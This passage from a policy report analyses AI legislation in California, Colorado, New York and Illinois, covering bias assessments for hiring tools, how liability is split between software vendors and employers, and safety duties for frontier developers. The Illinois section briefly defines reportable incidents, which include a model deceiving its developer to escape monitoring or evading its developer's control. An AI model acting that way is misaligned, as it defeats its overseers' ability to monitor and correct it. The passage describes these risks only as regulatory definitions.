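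Workday replied that the law should treat a decision made by software differently from one made by an informed person who uses the software's advice and is accountable for the result. It called impact assessments "tried and tested" and said California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance in the state.

Workday's distinction is sensible in principle, because a manager who studies each application can catch the software's mistakes. But a company would have trouble proving that its managers do this, and on that point the critics had the better argument. Suppose the vendor's brochure says that the hiring software "supports recruiters", but the retailer's managers never open low-scoring applications. The software controls those rejections in practice, although the vendor neither designed nor marketed it to do so. Under Workday's wording, the vendor could argue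 that the rules did not apply, and the regulators it relied on for oversight might never learn that the tool existed.

### AB 2930 gains Microsoft and loses Workday

AB 2930 was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt. Workday had also supported her first, AB 331, in 2023, but dozens of business groups opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and associations of retailers and grocers. They agreed with the aim of reducing bias, but said that people discriminate with or without software and that the technology might eventually reduce discrimination. They also called a private right to sue "simply not feasible" for such a new technology.

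*California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) describes Bauer-Kahan's new bill, which dropped the private right to sue, left existing workplace discrimination law alone, and made it easier for a company to avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation. Microsoft, which had taken no position in 2023, now supported the bill. Bauer-Kahan said this "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition." She still expected resistance from "all the people who called me last year" to ask for an exemption for their industry.

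In April 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the bill still covered tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. By late June it covered any tool that was a "substantial factor", so a tool that only advised a manager would also need an assessment. The June version also put the privacy agency in charge of collecting assessments and imposing fines.

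Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reported that Workday moved from endorsing the bill to "support if amended" before the session ended. Morse called the situation disappointing and blamed earlier amendments. The new trigger is the most likely reason, because it removed the distinction Workday had promoted since 2023. Workday withdrew its full support over the details, without turning against assessments in general. Yandle would expect this of a bootlegger, but a company that sincerely thought the broader bill unworkable would have done the same.

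In mid-August the appropriations committee narrowed the bill to employment decisions to reduce its cost, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024). The bill no longer covered software for landlords, lenders and hospitals, but it still covered Workday's hiring software. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on 31 August.

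### Unions take over from vendors

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018. Service Employees International Union California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). The Assembly passed it 50 to 16. In a coalition letter that August, the technology trade group TechNet (2025) warned of a "de-facto restraint on technology under the guise of an impact assessment bill" and asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 employees or fewer. In September Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill for a year to allow more time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and the bill's opponents, of whom CalMatters (2025) counted more than 70.

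When the bill returned in August 2026, it no longer required impact assessments, which Colorado had dropped from its law that May. The Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) notes that amendments had also removed third-party audits. Vendors would only have to give their customers instructions and technical information. Employers and other users would still have to notify people and let them appeal unfavourable decisions.

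Business groups opposed this version too. Their main complaint in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) was that the bill covered tools that "merely assist" people as well as tools that replace them. Workday had used the same distinction three years earlier to shape a law it supported. In the alert, the groups also asked for enforcement by the attorney general alone, 60 days to correct violations and a ban on stricter local rules. The bill seems to have died without a final vote, because GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed it as waiting on the Senate floor on 1 September, the day after the session ended.

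Unions had more success with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after vetoing a similar bill the year before. Under the act, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker about the system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). These duties fall on the employer and do not cover rejecting job applicants. CalChamber led the opposition, complaining of "overly broad definitions" (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The unions had political leverage that the vendors lacked. Labour leaders had told Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run, and he signed seven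 (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

Outside audits gained support in the same session. WilmerHale describes AB 1405 and SB 813 as a state-recognised framework for auditing AI that includes independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia have comparable laws. If these laws lead to shared standards for auditors, Workday's 2023 objection will be much weaker.

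A duty to assess survived in California through privacy regulations. The state's privacy law already called for rules on automated decisions, and in July 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA 2024) found that AB 2930 overlapped significantly with that law. The agency's rules, completed in September 2025, require a business to write a risk assessment if it uses automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on notices and opt-outs. The rules apply only to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To fall outside them, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the software's output, considers other information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to Workday's human-in-the-loop distinction, but it depends on what the reviewer does, not on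 how the vendor marketed the tool.

### What customers and frontier developers said

The previous section predicted that employers and other users would want vendors to do most of the work. The California record only partly supports this. In the Connected Commerce Council's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), small-business owners opposed costly duties even on the companies that make their AI tools, because they expected those companies to raise prices. CalChamber's 2026 alert lists the direct costs users would face: working out which systems and decisions the law covers, sending notices, handling appeals, training staff and keeping records.

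In the worked example, employers gained from the cheaper of two versions of a duty, but in Sacramento the realistic alternative was no new duty. Compared with no duty, even the cheaper version costs the 400 employers $2 million a year for their local checks, plus whatever the vendor adds to its price. An employer gains only if the assessment prevents a lawsuit or a bad hiring decision.

Other users seem to have focused on exemptions. The American Council of Life Insurers opposed AB 2930. By August 2026, AB 1018 contained special provisions for health organisations covered by federal privacy law. It also exempted companies covered by the main federal financial privacy law from the vendor's duties for software that makes financial decisions. These concessions fit Bauer-Kahan's account of the calls she received, but it is not clear from them which hospital or bank asked for which concession.

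Frontier developers had less reason to take part, because a company that trains a general-purpose model would have owed few of these duties. AB 2930 applied to firms that made decision tools or substantially modified an AI system for that purpose. AB 1018 excluded generative AI that its maker did not intend or advertise for profiling people in consequential decisions. Google, the only frontier developer named in the Senate committee's summary, opposed AB 2930. Microsoft has much the same mix of roles in the supply chain but took the opposite side, so those roles evidently do not determine the position of a company that has several.

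### Evidence on whether assessments and audits work

Two cases show that testing can find serious bias. According to the Senate committee's analysis of AB 2930, Amazon's own specialists discovered that an experimental hiring tool disadvantaged women. In the hospital case that BSA cites, a research team found the bias after the algorithm was in wide use. The Amazon case supports Workday's assumption that a company can detect bias in its own product. But the public learned of Amazon's finding from a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project, and might not have learned of it if it had been recorded only in a confidential assessment.

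New York City has tested a stricter rule. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that overrule or outweigh a human decision, a limit Workday noted with approval in 2023.

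In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it gives the software enough weight to be covered, and some may not use such software at all. Scherer had predicted this problem for the "controlling factor" wording, and New York's requirement for outside auditors did not prevent it.

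The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

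## Liability between the maker and the user of a tool: Colorado, 2024 to 2026

The California bills were mostly about who should examine a hiring tool and record the results. Colorado legislators spent two years on whether the company that made such a tool or the company that used it should pay when it discriminates. Employers, hospitals and schools had reason to want the maker to pay a share, and software vendors had reason to resist.

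### The duties in the 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Both the developer (the hiring-software vendor in the Denver example) and the deployer (the retailer) had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Under such a duty, a company is liable if it fails to take sensible precautions, but not if harm occurs despite them. The act also presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met all the act's other requirements.

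The vendor's other requirements were mainly to disclose information. It had to give the retailer a summary of its training data, a description of how it had tested for discrimination, instructions for use, and whatever else the retailer needed for an impact assessment. It also had to list on its website the high-risk systems it sold and explain how it managed their risks. If it found that its software had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report of this from a customer, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

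The retailer had more duties: it had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software every year and after any substantial modification, check annually that the software was not discriminating, and notify applicants before the decision. Rejected applicants could learn the main reasons, correct their data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the programme and the assessment if it used the software as intended and did not train it on its own data.

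This division of labour matches the more expensive rule in the earlier worked example, in which each of the vendor's 400 customers writes its own assessment of the same software. The vendor supplies information for those assessments but does not have to write one itself. California's AB 2930 would have required it to write one.

In September 2024, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) gave a state task force its opinion of the act in slides titled *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024). It approved of five features: the focus on high-risk uses, the distinction between developers and deployers, the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes, and enforcement by the attorney general alone. It asked for clarification of several definitions because the act might cover companies that do not develop high-risk systems. This was a fair point, since the act defined a developer as anyone who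 develops or substantially modifies any AI system. BSA also complained that the reporting duty assumed that a vendor stays in touch with its customers, but it made no requests about damages.

Two of the five features BSA liked, the assessments and the risk-management programmes, were duties for its members' customers. BSA had asked Congress to put similar duties on developers too, so it was not simply trying to pass the work on to customers. But the Colorado version cost vendors little, so BSA's praise is weak evidence that they would have accepted an expensive one.

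### Did the 2024 law make both companies liable?

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of who would have paid damages under the 2024 act, SB 205. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists "joint and several liability" under the old law in a table comparing it with the new one. Holland & Knight describes a liability framework as "absent from SB 205".

The signed text supports Holland & Knight's reading. It contains no clause that divides damages between a developer and a deployer, or that makes either pay for the other. Shook, Hardy & Bacon may have been thinking of a bill from August 2025, which did contain such a clause until legislators removed it. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. The act gave individuals no right to sue but preserved their existing claims and remedies, so a rejected applicant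 could still have sued under older discrimination laws, which would have determined who paid.

Colorado's 2024 law already limited vendors' duty of care to the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it calls it significant that vendors are now generally not liable when customers use a tool in unintended ways. The larger change in 2026 was to name vendors as possible defendants in discrimination lawsuits.

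### Sunday's deal and Monday's collapse

Governor Polis signed the 2024 act reluctantly and urged legislators to amend it before its February 2026 effective date. They failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 regular session. In August he called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall, and also put the AI law on the agenda.

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had written the 2024 act, proposed to replace it. The original version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have dropped the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, and required companies to disclose more instead. The Denver retailer, for example, would have had to give the applicant a list of the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the score.

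The bill also made the developer and the deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law "facilitated by" the deployer's use of the system. To do this, it set aside a Colorado statute under which a defendant in an injury case generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If the rejected applicant won $100,000 and the court found the vendor 30% at fault and the retailer 70%, the applicant could collect the full amount from the vendor. The vendor would then have to try to recover $70,000 from the retailer, and would bear most or all of that loss if the retailer had gone bankrupt.

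To avoid liability, a vendor had to prove that the violation resulted from the customer's misuse of the software and that it had taken "all reasonable steps available, contractual or otherwise" to prevent that misuse. It also had to show either that it did not intend and could not have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically prohibited it in its disclosures. Suppose the vendor's instructions forbade automatic rejection, but the retailer automatically rejected everyone who scored below 60. The vendor would satisfy the last condition. But if it could have removed the automatic-rejection setting and did not, a court might well find that it had not taken all reasonable steps.

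Committee amendments in the Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act* kept this liability clause, so the main dispute remained. They did exempt developers who release every component of a system as open source, let insured banks combine their notices to customers, and excuse public bodies from some disclosures if people could get the information through a records request.

On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. By Monday morning, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported, it was falling apart, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but that "big tech" objected because "they don't like the liability". Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest. "They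 don't want to be responsible," she said of the technology companies in a later report by The Colorado Sun (2025).

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the provision, called joint liability "harmful" and warned of "higher legal risks for all businesses", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). BSA's policy director, Meghan Pensyl, said that the proposed deal "fell short" and welcomed the delay as a chance to write clearer rules. Her quoted remarks did not single out liability, but judging by BSA's letters the following year, it almost certainly mattered to the group.

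Both sides describe liability as a central problem. They disagree about whether business had accepted the deal. Rodriguez may have had other business groups in mind, but the state's Chamber of Commerce was urging legislators to vote no. Employers as well as vendors had reason to oppose the deal, because joint and several liability could also have made the retailer pay the full $100,000 for a fault that was mostly the vendor's. The sponsors did not say which companies they meant by "big tech". The phrase could cover frontier developers, cloud companies and enterprise vendors, so it does not establish which part of the supply chain caused the deal to fail.

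Rodriguez complained that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 act than accept the compromise. If so, it preferred a law that required a lot of paperwork to one with less paperwork and more liability. That would be a rational choice for a vendor, since its customers would do most of the paperwork. But the real alternative to the compromise in August was a delay and another chance to weaken the act, which any company that disliked both versions could support.

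Legislators settled for delaying the start of the 2024 act to 30 June 2026 and removed everything else from the bill. The House passed it 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3, and all but two of the votes against came from Democrats.

### The working group and the xAI suit

Polis then appointed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders. Unlike an earlier task force, which had argued in public, this group met in private for several months. In mid-March 2026 it released a proposal that every member had approved, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). The Sum & Substance's editor is a vice president of the Colorado Chamber, so the outlet is not neutral, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon likewise report that the legislature adopted the group's proposal almost verbatim. Meeting in private probably made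 concessions easier, but it left little public evidence of who conceded what.

xAI, the frontier developer founded by Elon Musk, asked a federal court to block the 2024 act. The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit, after a federal executive order in December 2025 called for challenges to state AI laws. Before the court ruled, xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked it to pause enforcement, and the judge agreed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 11 June to file that request against the new law.

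A company that trains general-purpose models had less at stake in the 2024 act than a hiring-software vendor, because most of the duties concerned high-risk systems. The act still affected such companies because it required anyone offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers to make sure consumers knew it was AI, unless this was obvious. The 2026 law has no such general requirement.

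Davis Wright Tremaine lists the lawsuit as one of the pressures to rewrite the law. The lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to act, but the working group's proposal better explains what they enacted.

### The 2026 law and the Denver applicant

SB 26-189 covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Denver software qualifies because the retailer uses its scores to choose among applicants. From January 2027, the applicant can sue the vendor, the retailer or both under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly told courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault for the violation".

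The table compares this rule with the August 2025 bill, using the same illustrative award of $100,000 and the same 30–70 split.

| Situation | August 2025 bill | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | Applicant can collect $100,000 from either, which can then seek the other's share | Vendor pays $30,000 and retailer pays $70,000 |
| Retailer is bankrupt | Vendor pays $100,000 | Vendor pays $30,000 and applicant loses $70,000 |
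| Vendor is bankrupt | Retailer pays $100,000 | Retailer pays $70,000 and applicant loses $30,000 |
| Retailer used the software in a way the vendor never intended or supported | Vendor escapes only if it proves misuse and took all reasonable steps to prevent it | Vendor pays nothing |

When both companies are solvent, the two rules divide the final cost in the same way. The main difference is who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Under the 2025 bill, the other company does; under the 2026 law, the applicant does. The 2026 law allows joint and several liability only where existing law already permits it.

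"Relative fault" may be hard to apply. The act does not define fault, and a disparate-impact claim can succeed without proof that anyone was careless or meant to discriminate. A court might compare how much each company contributed to the result, how easily each could have prevented it, or how carefully each behaved. These tests could lead to very different shares of liability for the same rejected application.

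A vendor is liable only if the customer used the software in a way that the vendor "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so the limit protects vendors less than the phrase "intended use" suggests. If the retailer wrote its own program to reject everyone below 60, against the vendor's instructions, the vendor would have a strong defence. If the vendor's staff set up that cut-off at the retailer's request, the vendor "configured" the use, even if its brochure described the software as supporting recruiters. Companies could more easily have avoided Workday's model bill through careful advertising, because it relied on how they had developed, modified and marketed their tools.

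Contracts can change this division of liability less than usual. Suppose the retailer had agreed to cover all the vendor's legal losses. The act voids that promise as far as it covers the vendor's own discriminatory acts or omissions, so the vendor could not pass its $30,000 back to the retailer. Nor could a large retailer make a small vendor cover the retailer's share. A vendor can still demand an indemnity for uses it never intended or supported, provided it gave the customer the required documents. Both companies can also buy insurance. They can still bargain over the price of the software, as Coase described, but they cannot use the indemnity that would most directly reverse the law's division of liability.

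The law no longer requires impact assessments or imposes a duty of care. The vendor still has to describe the software's intended uses, known limitations and known harmful uses, and explain how to monitor it. It must also tell customers about important updates. The retailer must notify applicants that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a rejection, describe the software's role. The applicant can then correct factual errors in the data and ask a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both companies must keep compliance records for three years.

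Dropping the assessments saves employers money, but it may also make it harder to divide fault between employer and vendor. An annual assessment would have recorded how the retailer used the software, whether the vendor intended that use and what risks the retailer had noticed. Without it, the applicant's lawyer will have to reconstruct much of this from contracts, settings and change logs.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties. If a violation seems curable, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to correct it, a rule that expires in January 2030. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told legislators that the attorney general's office lacked the resources to handle the number of violations he expected, and asked for a private right to sue. The act's budget supports his claim about resources. It gives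 the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will need two-fifths of one employee.

### Who testified on 5 May

The Senate's business committee heard the bill on 5 May 2026. No witness opposed it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026), its supporters included the Colorado Hospital Association, the Colorado Association of School Executives, the Colorado Technology Association, the state's main teachers' union and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado. The Colorado Chamber, the American Innovators Network, the Consumer Data Industry Association, Consumer Reports and several labor groups testified in favor of amending it. The committee approved the bill five to none.

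Hospitals and schools had good reason to be satisfied with the law. It exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions. These organisations must still give patients a general notice about advanced technology, and more detail if software helps decide who receives financial assistance. Schools can use the notice, correction and appeal procedures they already have under the federal student privacy law. These concessions reduce compliance costs, and the liability section lets hospitals and schools share damages with a vendor.

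The hospital exemption does not mention the liability section, so a hospital and its vendor can apparently still share fault for a discriminatory decision. But under the exemption, the section that defines "developer" and "deployer" does not apply, and the liability rules depend on those definitions. A court may have to decide what legislators meant.

Most amendments that witnesses requested concerned enforcement and disclosure. The American Innovators Network wanted the 60-day correction period to continue after 2030, particularly for small developers whose products would be used by much larger companies. Labor groups wanted to remove the period. TechNet worried that notices to rejected applicants might reveal proprietary information. The AFL-CIO, a labor federation, objected to losing the risk analyses and impact assessments in the 2024 act.

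The official record lists the Chamber's president, Loren Furman, as testifying to amend the bill, while The Sum & Substance described her in a photo caption as testifying "for" it. She praised the bill in her testimony for balancing the interests of businesses and consumers. The Chamber probably accepted the bill but wanted further changes, which would make both descriptions accurate. It had opposed joint and several liability in August 2025, so a rule under which each company pays only its own share removed its main stated objection.

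The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group central to the negotiations, backed a bill that made some of the state's technology companies potential defendants. Vendors were therefore not united against the liability section. The association may have judged that relative fault was the best rule available, or that its members would gain more from ending the 2024 act's other duties than lose through liability. No frontier developer or individual software vendor spoke in its own name.

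### BSA's letter and what vendors can see

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) took a harder line the next day in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Writing for BSA, Pensyl welcomed the lighter disclosure duties but called the liability rules "unworkable". She argued that vendors often do not know how a customer reached a decision and cannot reduce the risk of discrimination when the customer makes that decision. BSA preferred a law that would give each company clear duties and hold it liable for failing to carry them out. It suggested a duty of care, ideally with a list of steps that would satisfy it. BSA also wanted narrower definitions of six terms, including "developer" and "consequential decision", and warned that other states might copy Colorado.

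Part of this is right. The Denver vendor does not know whether a manager read the applicant's file, disliked the interview or had already promised the job to someone else. If the vendor had to pay for all these decisions, it would be insuring its customers against their own conduct. The August 2025 bill came close to requiring this, at least where a customer could not pay.

Under the 2026 law, a vendor pays only for its own share of the fault, and only when its software materially influenced the decision and the customer used it in a way the vendor intended or supported. The manager's private promise should not increase what the vendor owes. BSA's argument is a good reason for these limits, but not for exempting vendors from discrimination claims. A vendor that chose what to score and how much weight to give it controlled part of the decision, even if it never saw the rest.

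Vendors can also see more than the letter implies. Many run the software on their own or rented servers and process every application. Workday stated in court filings in *Mobley v. Workday* that some 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its software during the relevant period. A vendor with access to records from many employers may be able to detect a pattern that none of them could find alone. Suppose the Denver retailer receives applications from 50 men and 50 women, and the software recommends 15 of the men and 10 of the women. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the same thing happened at all 400 of the vendor's customers, the software would have recommended 6,000 of 20,000 men and 4,000 of 20,000 women, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

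This reply has limits. The vendor may not know applicants' sex or race, its contracts may restrict what it can do with customers' data, and different jobs attract different applicants. But vendors draft many of those contracts and could ask for permission to test, though they have less reason to ask if the law never makes them pay for discrimination.

BSA's preferred duty of care could leave its members' customers liable for flaws in the members' software. If a vendor takes every reasonable precaution and its software still disadvantages older applicants without a good business reason, the vendor owes nothing under a duty of care. A retailer using the software may still lose a disparate-impact case, because such claims concern results, and would then pay for a scoring rule it could not inspect. The 2026 law at least lets a court assign some of the damages to the vendor.

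The Business Software Alliance (BSA) also did not use the letter to ask Colorado to keep its impact assessments, which the state was about to abolish. In 2023 BSA had told Congress that the country needed legislation requiring such assessments, and in 2024 it had praised Colorado's. BSA may have thought the matter was settled so late in the session, but it still used the letter to resist liability and narrow the law's scope. This fits the prediction that vendors will support assessments as long as they do not add much liability, and it suggests that avoiding liability was BSA's higher priority.

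Legislators did not give BSA what it wanted on liability. A week after the hearing, the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, with few changes. Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won". Kjersten Forseth, who spoke for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, saw the liability section as a reason to support the bill. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that she was encouraged by "a path to hold developers accountable".

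For vendors, the new law dropped the assessments and added a liability clause, which was nearly the opposite of what BSA had asked for. Employers must now provide notices and human review instead of an annual assessment, and vendors share the damages.

### Beyond Colorado

Colorado's law will not settle liability for vendors whose tools employers use across the country. The Mobley case, which remained undecided after its latest ruling in June 2026, rests on federal law and on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Colorado's rules on relative fault and intended use apply to claims under state anti-discrimination laws, so a vendor could not rely on them against a federal claim like Mobley's.

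The case also shows why vendors might value Colorado's rule more than BSA's letter suggests. Mobley sued only Workday. In a similar case under Colorado law, the vendor could argue that most of the fault lay with the employers. If a court found the vendor 30% at fault, the applicant might have to sue dozens of employers separately to collect the other 70%. Under joint and several liability, suing the vendor alone would have been enough. However, Mobley had to persuade a judge that a software company could count as an agent, while a Colorado applicant can rely on a statute that names developers as possible defendants.

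In Maryland, the dispute extended from hiring tools to chatbots. On 10 March 2026, two months before its Colorado letter, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote to a Maryland Senate committee about SB 827, a consumer protection and product liability bill. According to BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), the bill would have imposed strict liability on a wide range of AI systems, so an injured person would not have to prove that the company was careless. The bill would also have let individuals sue, required monthly safety tests, and required companies to get users' consent before training AI on their input.

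BSA objected that strict liability depends on "outcomes rather than conduct", and that outcomes depend heavily on how a customer uses a tool. The argument is stronger in Maryland than in Colorado. A software company that adds a general chatbot to its product cannot foresee everything a customer will do with it, and reasonable precautions would not protect it from a strict-liability claim. But American product liability law usually gives manufacturers some protection against unforeseeable misuse, which BSA did not mention. Another advantage of strict liability over a duty of care is that it gives a company a reason to look for precautions that nobody yet expects of it.

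The two letters describe the alternative in nearly the same words, with the same examples of drivers, doctors and companies that make ordinary products. Both call the liability rules "unworkable", although Colorado's rule depends on relative fault and Maryland's would not have required fault. BSA therefore objected to more than strict liability. It preferred that a public regulator enforce specific duties, rather than that a court divide damages after someone had been harmed, and in Maryland it asked that only the attorney general be able to enforce the law.

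## Safety duties on frontier developers

BSA told Colorado and Maryland legislators that it preferred specific duties enforced by a public regulator to lawsuits after someone had been harmed. Three states have adopted roughly that kind of duty for frontier developers: California in SB 53, New York in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). BSA opposed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to obey these laws, supported the strictest of the three.

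### One model under the Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, and the heaviest duties start in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Suppose the frontier developer in the Denver example trains a new model in 2028. It must first publish a safety framework, a written plan for catastrophic risks, on its website. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,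 or evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer chooses the framework's thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the model could become dangerous. One threshold might be the ability to help a biology student make a pathogen the student could not have made alone. The developer tests for that ability and, if the model has it, takes the precautions described in the framework, such as blocking questions about pathogens or guarding the model's weights more closely. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who copied them could run the model.) The law penalises a company for ignoring its own framework but sets no minimum safety standard, so a company with modest standards can comply fairly easily.

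The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. It also requires summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models the company uses internally. A model that helps write the company's code, for example, could do damage before any customer has access to it.

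The developer must report an incident to the state within 72 hours, or alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report dangers or violations without retaliation, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel.

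Every year an independent auditor checks whether the developer has complied. According to the Senate-passed text, the auditor can see unredacted documents, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so for them the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue. These companies would probably worry more about having an unfavourable audit report on their websites.

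### What legislators dropped and what they restored

The first major bill of this kind was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. BSA (2024) described the bill's duties in a letter that June. A developer would have had to adopt safeguards before training a model, and could not have started training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the model and any versions that other companies had modified. Every year, a senior executive would have had to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

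Amendments in August 2024 removed the agency and the perjury clause. The final bill still allowed the attorney general to sue a developer whose violation led to death, injury or property damage. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

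Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later in a much lighter form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, found no shutdown duty in any later bill it examined. It also reports that legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. In its headline, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as one that "trades away safety and liability provisions".

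New York followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators accept a negotiated amendment, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Early versions required an audit and protected whistleblowers, but CSIS found neither provision in the final text. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that New York kept a one-time audit, but CSIS is more likely to be right because it compared the laws duty by duty.

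| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | No, after a late deletion | No, after a late deletion | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
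| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No, after a late deletion | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| State lawsuits over harm | Yes | Only for breaking the law's own duties | Only for breaking the law's own duties | Only for breaking the law's own duties |

Illinois therefore restored the audit and the whistleblower protections, but not the liability. Its law creates no right for individuals to sue, but the Senate-passed text leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a victim of a catastrophe could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

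CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed while those that mirror industry practice became law. This matches the prediction that frontier developers would accept duties to do what they already do. Such duties still have some effect. In Illinois, a developer that wanted to cut back its testing to catch up with a rival would have to publish and justify the change.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on liability

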